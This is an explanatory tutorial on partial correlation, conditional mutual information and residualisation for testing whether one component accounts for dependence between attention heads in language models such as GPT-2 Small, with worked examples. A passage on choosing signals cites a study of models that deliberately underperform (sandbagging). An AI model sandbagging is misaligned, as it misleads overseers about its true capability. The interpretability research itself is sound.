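# Conditional mutual information and residualisation for detecting mediated dependencies between model components

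## What it means for one component to account for the dependence between two others

The outputs of a language model's components often rise and fall together as the model processes text. Two components, A and B, may vary together because one feeds the other, because a third component feeds both, or because the same features of the text drive both. To test whether a third component, C, accounts for the dependence, an analyst measures how strongly A and B depend on each other, then measures again after removing what C contributes (residualisation) or holding C fixed (conditional mutual information). If no dependence remains, C accounts for it statistically. That result does not establish that A acts on B through C, because several causal arrangements produce it.

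A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can record and alter, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to break activations into simpler pieces). The third component, C, is called the hub. In network science, a hub is a node with many strong connections, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses the word in that sense for head 7 in layer 4 of the language model GPT-2 Small. In a residualisation test, the hub is only the component suspected of accounting for the dependence between the other two, and it may turn out to account for none of it.

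### How components influence one another

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small this vector has 768 entries and begins as an embedding of the token and its position. Each layer adds to it in two stages. First, attention heads working in parallel bring in information from other tokens. Then an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network) processes each token's vector separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

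Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most later work follows. A component "reads" by applying a linear projection to the residual stream, and "writes" by adding its output vector back in. If xₙ is the stream as it enters layer n, then

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (sum of the head outputs in layer n) + (MLP output in layer n)

and the stream at any depth is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added.

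A vector that a head adds in layer 2 is therefore still part of the sum in layer 9, unless another component has cancelled it by adding its negative. A head in layer 9 can read it directly. Elhage and colleagues describe this link with "virtual weights", the output matrix of the earlier component multiplied by the input matrix of the later one, which give the extent to which the second reads what the first wrote. The layer-2 head can also act indirectly, by changing what a component in layer 5 reads and therefore the output that component passes to the layer-9 head. Li and Subramani (2026) conclude in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that any component can influence any component downstream of it. Two components many layers apart have one direct route between them and many indirect ones.

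Heads in the same layer are an exception. They all read the same stream before any of them has written to it, so within one pass through the model neither of two such heads can act on the other, and any dependence between them must come from upstream. Where the architecture does allow one component to influence another, only measurement can show whether it does. A single head works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces and never interact. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found models passing features through low-rank subspaces of this kind.

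### How a fixed network yields random variables

A trained network is deterministic, so the same text always produces the same activations. A component such as an attention head has a probability distribution only because the input text is chosen at random. If we draw an input x at random from some collection and run the model, the number we record from component A is a function of x, so it is random too. A therefore has a mean, a variance and a joint distribution with B and C, which we can estimate by repeating this over many inputs.

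Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They ran the model once over 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and recorded the length of the vector each head added at each token. They then correlated the resulting 144 series pair by pair. In a second version, they first regressed the length of the residual stream out of every series, reasoning that all heads read from that stream and would vary together for that reason alone. They treat the resulting connections as correlational and leave causal claims to interventions.

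Any claim about dependence is relative to a set of inputs. Two attention heads may vary together across sentences about people handing each other things but be unrelated across computer code. A property that all the inputs share doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing to any correlation, even if the model relies on it heavily.

The input is also a cause of every activation. Fixing the entire input makes every component constant, so the input trivially accounts for every dependence in the network. A finding about a hub is interesting to the extent that the hub accounts for what A and B share while carrying much less information than the whole input.

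### Measures of dependence

Two components A and B are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their marginal distributions, p(a,b) = p(a)p(b), and dependent otherwise. If they are dependent, learning the value of one can change the probabilities for the other.

Photographs of cats show how a third variable can account for the dependence between two others. In a large set of photographs, if the left half of one contains a cat's head, the right half is more likely than usual to contain a cat's tail, so the two halves are dependent. Among photographs labelled "cat", the head is a much weaker clue to the tail, because the label has already established that there is a cat. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026), a study of image-generating models, uses the cat label as a common cause that explains the correlation between head and tail. The label need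 not explain all of the correlation, since the direction the head faces would still help in guessing where the tail is.

The most familiar measure of dependence is the correlation coefficient, the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations:

ρ(AB) = cov(A,B) / (sd(A) · sd(B))

Correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures only the linear part of a relationship. If A is distributed symmetrically around zero and B equals A², their correlation is zero even though A completely determines B.

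Mutual information (MI) has no such blind spot. It compares the actual joint distribution with the one that independence would give, and averages the logarithm of their ratio:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

For continuous variables, an integral over densities replaces the sum. MI also equals the uncertainty about A minus the uncertainty that remains once B is known. Natural logarithms give MI in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. MI is never negative, and it is zero only if A and B are independent.

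Conditional mutual information (CMI) makes the same comparison separately at each value of C and then averages over the values of C:

I(A;B|C) = Σ p(a,b,c) log [ p(a,b|c) / (p(a|c) p(b|c)) ]

This corresponds to sorting the photographs by label, measuring the dependence within each group, and averaging the results, with larger groups counting for more. When CMI is zero, A and B are independent given C, and C screens off A from B. The phrase "screens off" belongs to a tradition that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* sets out his 1956 account, in which C was an event that either happened or did not. A newer version of the entry extends the idea to a variable with many possible values, each of which should screen off A from B. Activations need this second form because they take a range of values.

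CMI is hard to estimate from data, and many analysts begin with a simpler quantity. Find the straight-line prediction of A from C that has the smallest average squared error, α + βC, and subtract it:

e(A) = A − (α + βC)

The regression residual e(A) is the part of A left after regressing A on C, and e(B) is defined the same way for B. Residualisation replaces A and B with these residuals, and the correlation between the residuals is the partial correlation, ρ(AB·C). If A, B and C jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the partial correlation is zero exactly when the CMI is zero. Otherwise, the two can disagree. When relationships are curved, the partial correlation can be nonzero even though A and B are independent given C, or zero even though they still depend on each other given C.

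The word "residual" has two unrelated meanings in this subject. The residual stream is a running total that components add to, while a regression residual is what remains after an analyst subtracts the regression's prediction from a variable. Some work involves both. For example, Li and colleagues regress the length of the residual stream out of each head's signal and correlate the regression residuals. Using the full phrases avoids confusion.

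### Three causal structures

Correlation, MI and their conditional versions describe a joint distribution, whereas causal claims describe what would happen if someone changed a component. An arrow from A to C means that changing A would change C. There are three basic ways that arrows can connect A and B through C.

In a chain A→C→B, A acts on C and C acts on B. C is then a mediator, a term that *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* reserves for a variable on the causal path from exposure to outcome. A and B are dependent, and conditioning on C removes the dependence if A has no other route to B. In a transformer, the residual stream always provides a direct route, and if A uses it, part of the dependence will normally remain after conditioning on C.

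In a common-cause structure, A←C→B, A and B are dependent because C affects both of them, although neither affects the other. Conditioning on C removes the dependence here too.

Conditioning on the hub has the opposite effect in a collider, A→C←B, where both components act on C. If nothing else connects A and B, they are independent, but conditioning on C makes them dependent. *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models* gives a medical example in which regular exercise and a blood pressure drug both affect a person's physiology. Among people with equally healthy readings, those who take little of the drug are more likely to exercise a lot, so the two causes are negatively correlated within this group even if they are unrelated in the population. Statisticians call this explaining away. An analyst who picks a collider as the hub can therefore mistake the resulting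 dependence for one transmitted through the network.

The collider betrays itself, at least in its pure form, because the dependence appears only after conditioning. The chain and the common cause cannot be told apart in this way, and a line of algebra is enough to show it. Write each joint distribution as a product that follows the arrows:

chain: p(a,b,c) = p(a) p(c|a) p(b|c)

common cause: p(a,b,c) = p(c) p(a|c) p(b|c)

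The first two factors in each line multiply to p(a,c), so a chain and a common cause can generate the same joint distributions. Correlation, partial correlation and CMI depend only on the joint distribution, so they cannot distinguish the two, however much data there is. Psychologists and epidemiologists met this problem earlier. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) concludes that mediation and confounding (the distortion that a common cause introduces) are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds.

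A transformer's computation runs in one direction, which helps distinguish mediators from common causes. A hub C that comes after both A and B cannot cause either, and one that comes before both cannot mediate between them. If C comes after A and before B, it cannot be a common cause, but it is not necessarily a mediator, even if it screens off A from B.

C can screen off A from B, with the layers in the right order for a chain A→C→B, even when A has no effect on B. Suppose a still earlier component U, or a word in the prompt, drives both A and C, and C alone drives B (A←U→C→B). A and B are then dependent, and they become independent given C, but changing A directly would not change B. Only an intervention on the model can distinguish this structure from a chain.

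### The indirect-object-identification circuit

One small, closely studied part of a real model contains all of these structures and has become a standard test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object; "John", the subject, appears twice. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

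Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. A model can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. To find the attention heads that carry out this procedure, the researchers worked backwards from the answer. They replaced a head's output along chosen routes with its output on a sentence about three other people, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. They identified 26 heads with seven different roles.

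| Role | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pick up that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
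| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to a name and push the prediction away from it |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all three name movers at once, but the model's average preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Backup heads, most of which had contributed little before, had compensated for the loss. The team suspected, but did not test, that this resulted from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours models that still work when parts are missing.

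Whether a head is a mediator, a common cause or a collider depends on which pair of components an analyst is studying. For example, an S-inhibition head is the mediator in the chain from a duplicate-token head to a name mover. It also acts on more than one name mover, which makes it a common cause of their activity. It is a collider for duplicate-token and induction heads because it receives signals from both.

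The real circuit is more complicated than the diagrams. Duplicate-token and induction heads both respond to the position of the first "John", so they are likely to vary together even without conditioning. There are also four S-inhibition heads. An analyst who treats one of them as the hub should expect the dependence between a duplicate-token head and a name mover to shrink, but probably not to vanish, because the other three can carry the same signal.

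The arrows in this circuit come from interventions, so it can serve as an imperfect check on purely statistical methods. With every other head knocked out, the 26 heads recover 87% of the model's average preference for the right name. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so their account is incomplete. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for any real-world transformer. Role names such as "name mover" also describe what a head does on these sentences and may not describe what it does elsewhere. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for IOI and five other tasks from five newer models, and found that removing another task's heads and MLP blocks hurt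 performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own.

Partial correlation was already in use when Ronald Fisher worked out its sampling distribution in 1924, and researchers later applied it to networks of genes. From the 1990s onwards, neuroscientists mapped the brain by correlating activity between regions and regressing out signals common to all of them. Li and colleagues (2026) and *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) adapted these methods to attention heads.

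## Choosing the components, the signal and the hub

A partial correlation needs one number from each component at each observation, but an attention head in GPT-2 Small produces 768 numbers at every token. Before running any regression, an analyst has to decide what to record from each head, which tokens to record it on, and which head to treat as the hub. Any of these decisions can create or hide a dependence.

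### The signal

The fullest option is the head's whole output vector. A head in GPT-2 Small computes its output as 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix then maps to the 768 entries of the residual stream, so recording the 64 loses nothing. But 64 numbers will explain part of A by chance, even if the hub is unrelated to A. In that case, a regression of A on p predictors with n independent observations has an average R² (the share of A's variance explained) of p/(n−1). With 64 predictors and 200 prompts that is 0.32, and with 65 prompts the fit is perfect.

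Keeping only a few principal directions reduces the problem. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a study of models that underperform on purpose, takes each head's output at the last token of each question, subtracts the average, and keeps the directions along which the output varies most. It then applies canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of each head's numbers such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. This can find a link between two heads that write in quite different directions. But the directions with the most variance may not be the ones a later head reads, and a weak, consistent signal can fall outside them. An analyst who already knows which subspace the later head reads would do better to project onto that.

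The signal that takes the least compute is the norm (length) of a head's output vector, which Li and colleagues used. With only one number per head, they could analyse all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in about 15 minutes on a single GPU. They acknowledge that the norm measures how much a head writes but not in which direction.

The choice of signal can matter a great deal. Suppose heads A and B both write a vector of length 5 on the same half of all tokens, and a vector of length 1 on the rest. A writes along a direction u, forwards or backwards depending on some property of the text. B writes along a perpendicular direction v, forwards or backwards depending on an unrelated property. Each property holds half the time, whatever the length. The two lengths then correlate at exactly 1, but the signed outputs correlate at 0. A and B share only the timing of their long and short outputs, which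 amounts to 1 bit of mutual information, and a later head that reads only u receives nothing from B.

Conversely, the norm of a component's output can stay nearly constant while the content changes completely. For example, a name mover that copies "Mary" on one sentence and "John" on the next may write vectors of about the same length.

The norm still carries some information about a head's role. When Li and colleagues grouped GPT-2 Small's heads by the correlations between their norms, 85% of the heads in the indirect-object circuit were in the group that held most heads of their own role. The figure was 70% for a network with random weights and about 66% when they shuffled the role labels, so the gain is moderate. The norm suits a first survey of many heads, but a partial correlation of zero between norms doesn't show that the hub screens off what the heads write.

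### The sample

An analyst can run the model on ordinary text or on prompts written for one task. Ordinary text gives a general picture, but the results depend on which text is used. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for sets of MLP outputs that become active together. They derived ten template sets and searched for them in further samples of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. In Qwen2.5-3B, one template appeared 64 times in code and never in the other three kinds of text, while another appeared between 55 and 73 times in each kind. Their criterion for a match was loose (an overlap of a fifth of the combined neurons), but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 64 to none.

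Task prompts have a different advantage: the analyst knows what should happen at each position. In the indirect-object task, duplicate-token heads and name movers work at different tokens, so the analyst has to record A at one token and B at another to study the dependence between them. Correlating the two heads token by token, as is usual on ordinary text, can miss a dependence that attention carries from one position to a later one.

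Recording one position per prompt also makes the observations independent if the prompts are independent. Prompts built from a few templates are not fully independent, because a template's wording can affect every head.

Tokens from one document are less independent, because a passage about football is still about football ten tokens later, and activations reflect that. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how the similarity between a layer's activations at two positions in the same text depends on the distance between them. In five language models, the total similarity rose more or less steadily with depth. Some of it came from features that stay active over long runs of tokens, and some from an average activation that differs from text to text. Shuffling the token positions within each text left only the similarity due to the average activation.

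The result is that a large number of tokens may contain rather little evidence. Schmittmann, Jahfari and colleagues (2015), in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, used a rough correction for this in simulated brain recordings:

n′ = n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring observations and n′ is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. At ρ = 0.5, 500 observations are worth 167. At ρ = 0.8, the 100,000 tokens that Li and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small would be worth about 11,000.

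Even this count may be too high, because the formula assumes that the correlation dies away quickly. For a signal that changes only between passages, the right count is the number of passages. Li and colleagues cut their text into windows of 1,024 tokens, which gives 97 passages. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, or 0.003 for 100,000 observations and 0.10 for 97. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore 16 standard errors from zero with 100,000 observations, but only half a standard error with 97. For most heads, the right count is presumably somewhere between the two.

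Taking one token per document avoids the problem but gives a smaller sample. Alternatively, one can keep every token and resample whole documents when estimating the uncertainty. Li and colleagues generated comparison data by splitting each head's signal into waves and shifting the waves at random, which preserves how smoothly the signal varies but destroys its alignment with other heads. A correlation clearly stronger than those in the comparison data shows that two heads vary together, but not why they do.

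Often the reason is an unmeasured common cause. It may be the token itself, as when two heads both respond to commas. Position in the document is another common cause. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that activations spread over more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Topic is a third, and it affects whole documents.

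These common causes can make an irrelevant component look like a successful hub. Suppose some property T of the text, with variance 1, drives three heads, A, B and C, and none of the heads affects another. A and B each equal T plus independent noise of variance 1, and C equals T plus independent noise of variance 0.1. A and B correlate at 0.50, and their partial correlation given C is 0.08. C seems to account for nearly all of the dependence only because it tracks T closely.

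An analyst can reduce the problem by subtracting the average activation for each token type, position or document, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did in part of their analysis. But if A passes the topic to B through C, removing the topic also removes the dependence in question, so reporting the result with and without the subtraction is sensible.

### The hub

Section 1's rule about layer order excludes many candidates, since a mediator has to come after A and before B. The weights can narrow the choice further. Li and colleagues scored each pair of heads by the overall size of the virtual weights between them, which reflects what the later head could read from the earlier one, not what it does read on a particular text. The scores are a weak guide to how strongly pairs of heads vary together. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was −0.03 overall and 0.20 within the middle and late layers. Their main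 advantage is that they come from the weights alone, so an analyst can use them to pick a hub before looking at the activations.

A known circuit is a better basis for choosing the hub, where one exists. For instance, an S-inhibition head is a reasonable hub between a duplicate-token head and a name mover head. But researchers have mapped circuits for only a few tasks.

The third option is to choose the node with the most correlations, known as the node of highest degree. This needs no prior knowledge, but it is risky because correlations pass along chains. *Differential Network Analysis* (2020) gives an example in which node 1 has true links to nodes 2 and 3, each with a correlation of 0.8. If the relationships are linear and nothing else connects the nodes, 2 and 3 will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a threshold of 0.5 would add a false link between them. Schmittmann and colleagues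 drew a network of nine nodes with eight true links and no triangles. Its pairwise correlations formed all 84 triangles possible with nine nodes. When they kept only the eight strongest correlations, one node had four links instead of its true three, and two nodes lost all of theirs.

More data does not solve this problem. Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, simulated networks with known links and found that pairwise measures failed to control the number of false links as the recordings grew longer. The false links also led to overestimates of the number of nodes with very high degree.

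There is a simple algebraic reason to distrust the best-connected node. If every signal has variance 1, the sum of node i's correlations with all nodes, itself included, is

Σⱼ ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = cov(xᵢ, Σⱼ xⱼ)

which is its covariance with the total signal. As *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) explains, a node's summed correlations measure how closely it follows the average of all nodes. In a transformer, that average contains whatever all heads respond to, which is why Li and colleagues regressed out the residual-stream norm. A hub chosen by degree may simply be the head that best tracks the common input. Removing it would then weaken dependences all over the network, as removing C did in the example with T.

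Redundancy also raises a component's degree. Liu and Tian (2014), in *A Data-Driven Method to Reduce the Impact of Region Size*, showed that points in the brain have a high degree partly because they sit in large regions, surrounded by points that do the same thing. Having many near-duplicates would raise a head's degree in the same way. The ranking also depends on the measure. *Effects of Different Correlation Metrics and Preprocessing Factors*, a study of resting-state brain scans, found different hubs with plain correlation than with partial correlation.

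### Hub neurons in a language model

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-known use of degree in language models. The nodes, which they call neurons, are the individual coordinates of a layer's hidden state (896 per layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B). For each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, they correlated every pair of coordinates across the tokens and used the correlation as the strength of the link.

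Zheng and colleagues averaged these graphs over a large collection of web text for two Qwen2.5 models and picked the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were also hubs in every individual text. They compare this to the stable background network of the human brain. There could also be a simpler explanation, since a coordinate that tracks position or the overall size of the hidden state would correlate with many others in any text.

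They then set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Zeroing the coordinates with the highest degree cut accuracy by these amounts:

| Model size (parameters) | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 57.5% |
| 3 billion | 61.6% |
| 7 billion | 66.6% |
| 14 billion | 69.8% |

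In one control, zeroing randomly chosen coordinates lowered the score by less than 1%. In the other, zeroing the coordinates with the highest activation lowered it by at least 20%, but by less than zeroing the hubs did in every model. The larger falls from zeroing the hubs in larger models probably mean little. If the falls are relative to the original score, the largest model, which normally scores around 80%, ended up close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The smallest model, which starts below 50%, would have ended up there too.

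The experiment is good evidence that high-degree coordinates matter to the output, but it does not show that they account for the dependence between any two others, because nobody measured such a dependence before and after setting them to zero. The coordinates are also not components in the sense used here. Each is one dimension of the residual stream, so setting it to zero deletes what all the earlier heads and MLP blocks have added to that dimension. A control matched for variance would have helped. Replacing each coordinate with its average would also have helped, since zero may lie far outside the range that later layers normally receive.

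### How much linear dependence to expect

A drop in dependence after removing a hub is informative only if removing some other head would not have caused the same drop. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that it often would. The researchers ran Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B on 150 sequences of web text, about 30,000 tokens. They recorded every head's query, key and value vectors (the projections from which a head computes where to attend and what to copy). They then used linear regression to predict each head's vectors from those of other heads in the same or earlier layers.

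In Llama-3.1 8B, predicting an attention head's keys from a single other head gave a median R² of 0.57. Using the three best predictors gave a mean of 0.71, and using the five best gave 0.76. In the same network before training, one head explained less than 5% of another's variance on average, so the dependence arises during training. Adding predictors also raised R² for queries and values. During OLMo-2's training, a head's strongest predictors came to lie mostly in its own layer.

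The median of 0.57 is difficult to reconcile with an appendix that sorts the links by the distance between layers and gives mean values of only 0.25 to 0.29. Keys are also a favourable case, because heads in one layer compute them from the same residual stream at the same token. A head's output mixes information from many tokens, so it may be less predictable. Values seem to hold more information specific to each head than keys do. Replacing half of the heads' vectors with predictions lowered average accuracy on mathematics by 2.0 percentage points for keys and 4.3 for values.

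The numbers still give a baseline for a network with no hub, in which every pair of heads has the same correlation r. The partial correlation between any two heads, given any k others, is then r/(1 + kr). An R² of 0.57 corresponds to r = 0.75. Conditioning on any one head lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.43, conditioning on three lowers it to 0.23, and conditioning on five to 0.16. In this network, three heads would predict another with an R² of 0.68 and five with an R² of 0.71, not far below the 0.71 and 0.76 that the study found for hand-picked predictors.

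An analyst should therefore expect a large fall in measured dependence after conditioning on almost any small set of heads. It is more useful to compare the fall produced by the proposed hub with the falls produced by other heads in the same layer. If the hub's fall is no larger, the result reflects the general redundancy of the layer.

### Fixing the hub in advance

The analyst should specify the hub, signal and sample before seeing how much dependence each candidate hub removes. In their study of Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues similarly wrote down their hypotheses before collecting data. Because they had five tests to run, they used a significance threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01 for each.

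A search for a hub without such a correction will almost always find one. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 Small there are 142 candidates, and at the 5% level about seven will pass by chance. Novelli and Lizier handled a similar search by dividing their significance level by the number of nodes, which here would give 0.05/142, or about 0.00035. Searching over all 10,296 pairs as well means testing almost 1.5 million combinations. The 10,000 random shuffles that Li and colleagues used are far too few to establish significance at that scale. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (2025) recommends controlling the false discovery rate instead, which limits the expected share of false links among those reported.

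The right correction depends on the claim. A stricter threshold reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that a hub removes more dependence than a comparable head does. But it also makes it easier to conclude that nothing remains once the hub is removed, because leftover dependence has to be larger to count. Splitting the data works for both claims. The analyst searches for a hub in half of the documents and tests the winner once in the other half. The split has to be by document because, if tokens from the same document were in both halves, chance patterns from the search could reappear in the test.

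## Removing the hub by linear regression and measuring what remains

To illustrate the calculation, suppose an analyst runs GPT-2 Small on 200 independent indirect-object sentences and records one number per sentence from each of three heads: a duplicate-token head (A), a name mover (B), and the S-inhibition head suspected of being the hub (C). In this invented example, the correlation is 0.8 between A and C, 0.7 between B and C, and 0.7 between A and B.

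### The procedure

1. Centre the data by subtracting from A, B and C their averages over the sample. Dividing each by its standard deviation is optional, but it makes the coefficients in step 2 equal to correlations.
2. Regress A on C, and separately regress B on C, by ordinary least squares, the straight-line fit described in section 1.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. This gives two regression residuals for every sentence, e(A) and e(B).
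4. Correlate e(A) with e(B). The result is the partial correlation, ρ(AB·C).
5. Convert the partial correlation to information with −½ ln(1 − ρ²), and do the same for the raw correlation between A and B, so that the two can be compared.
6. Test whether the remaining dependence differs from zero, allowing for the regressions on C and for any dependence between observations.

*Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (Cliff, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) defines the partial correlation this way and derives tests for it.

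Suppose that on one sentence, A is 1.5, B is 0.2 and C is 1.0, measured in standard deviations from the average. From C alone, the regressions predict 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. Subtracting these predictions leaves an e(A) of 0.7 and an e(B) of −0.5. Both heads were above average on this sentence, which raises their raw correlation. But A was higher than predicted from C and B was lower, which lowers their partial correlation.

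### The formula for the partial correlation

The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate the partial correlation. If every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, the residuals are

e(A) = A − ρAC·C and e(B) = B − ρBC·C

Multiplying them out and averaging gives their covariance:

cov(e(A), e(B)) = ρAB − ρAC·ρBC − ρAC·ρBC + ρAC·ρBC = ρAB − ρAC·ρBC

By the same algebra, e(A) has variance 1 − ρAC² and e(B) has variance 1 − ρBC². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

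ρ(AB·C) = (ρAB − ρAC·ρBC) / √((1 − ρAC²)(1 − ρBC²))

If C accounted for all of the linear dependence between A and B, their correlation would be ρAC·ρBC = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and their partial correlation would be 0. Their actual correlation is 0.70, which leaves a covariance of 0.14 and a partial correlation of 0.14/√(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.327.

The partial correlation does not show how much of each signal survived the regression. In this example, 36% of A's variance and 51% of B's remain, but the share can be much smaller. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* reports that five other heads predict a head's keys in Llama-3.1 8B with a median R² of about 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With those five heads as a joint hub, about 15% of the variance would remain. If the original signals have unit variance, a partial correlation of 0.5 between two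 such residuals is a covariance of 0.075, so the residual variances are worth reporting too.

### The same result from a joint regression

Many analysts would instead predict B from A and C together:

B = b·A + c·C + error

The coefficient b equals the slope from regressing e(B) on e(A), by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Econometricians named the theorem after papers from 1933 and 1963, but Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, notes that statisticians have known the result since Yule's work in 1907. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives versions for a population and for a sample, so the equality is exact even in a finite sample.

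In the example, b is 0.14/0.36 = 0.389. Predicting A from B and C gives B a coefficient of 0.14/0.51 = 0.275. The partial correlation is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.389 × 0.275) = 0.327. If any of these three quantities is zero, the other two are as well, so testing whether one is zero is enough.

Regressing C out of only one variable is a common mistake. If the analyst residualises A but not B, the slope is still correct at 0.389, but the correlation is wrong, at 0.233. If the analyst residualises B but not A, the slope is also wrong, at 0.14. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) stresses that getting the right coefficient requires residualising the predictor but not the outcome. However, the residuals from the final regression match those of the joint regression only if the analyst residualises both.

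The textbook also warns against reading too much into the phrase "holding C constant". The theorem is purely algebraic. Regression subtracts a prediction from numbers the model has already produced, and does not actually hold C constant.

The hub can also be a category, such as a layer or a dataset. The analyst then regresses on one 0/1 indicator variable per category, which amounts to subtracting each category's average. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used this to study steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They looked for properties of the activations that predict how well a vector will work, including a signal-to-noise ratio that compares the distance between examples with and without the behaviour to the spread within each group. This ratio's correlation with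 steering success was between 0.69 and 0.82 in six models, and was still 0.74 across all the models after they controlled for layer.

Another property, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, had correlations of 0.16 to 0.39 in the individual models. Across all the models, the correlation was only 0.07 after controlling for layer, but 0.33 after controlling for dataset. Differences between layers therefore seem to explain most of this weaker relationship. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results as correlative and note that an unknown third variable could account for them.

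### From correlation to information

If A, B and C are jointly Gaussian, the partial correlation determines the conditional mutual information. The derivation uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy

H = ½ ln(2πe·v)

For jointly Gaussian variables, the variance of A given C is the same whatever value C takes, and it equals the variance of the regression residual e(A). Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, use this fact to write conditional entropy in terms of residual variance:

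H(A|C) = ½ ln(2πe·var(e(A)))

Learning B as well reduces the remaining variance. Regressing e(A) on e(B) explains a share ρ(AB·C)² of it, which leaves var(e(A))·(1 − ρ(AB·C)²). CMI is the difference between the two entropies:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C) = −½ ln(1 − ρ(AB·C)²)

With no hub, the same argument gives I(A;B) = −½ ln(1 − ρAB²). In the example, removing C reduces the information A and B share from 0.337 nats to 0.056 nats, a fall of 83%. If the correlation between A and B had been 0.56, removing C would have reduced the shared information from 0.188 nats to zero.

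*Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) treats this kind of conditional information as a comparison between two models, one predicting B from C and the other predicting B from C and A. The estimated CMI is the average gain in log-likelihood per observation from including A, which here is 0.056 nats per sentence, or about 11 nats over 200 sentences.

The 83% figure depends on the measure used. Removing the hub lowers the covariance by 80% (from 0.70 to 0.14), the correlation by 53% (from 0.70 to 0.327) and the squared correlation by 78% (from 0.49 to 0.107). The claim that a hub "removes most of the dependence" is therefore ambiguous without a named measure.

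The percentage is not a share of a causal effect on any of these scales, because a common cause can produce the same three correlations as a chain. Runge (2016), in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems*, calls the difference I(A;B) − I(A;B|C) the interaction information and notes that it can be negative, unlike a share of a whole. If A and B had correlated at 0.30, the partial correlation would have been −0.61, and conditioning on C would have raised the information from 0.047 to 0.230 nats.

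If the variables are not Gaussian, the formula still summarises the linear dependence left between the residuals, but its value can be higher or lower than the true CMI.

### Components with many dimensions

When each component provides several numbers, covariance matrices replace the variances. Let A have p dimensions, B have q and C have k. The covariance matrix of the residuals of A is

Σ(A|C) = Σ(A) − Σ(A,C) Σ(C)⁻¹ Σ(C,A)

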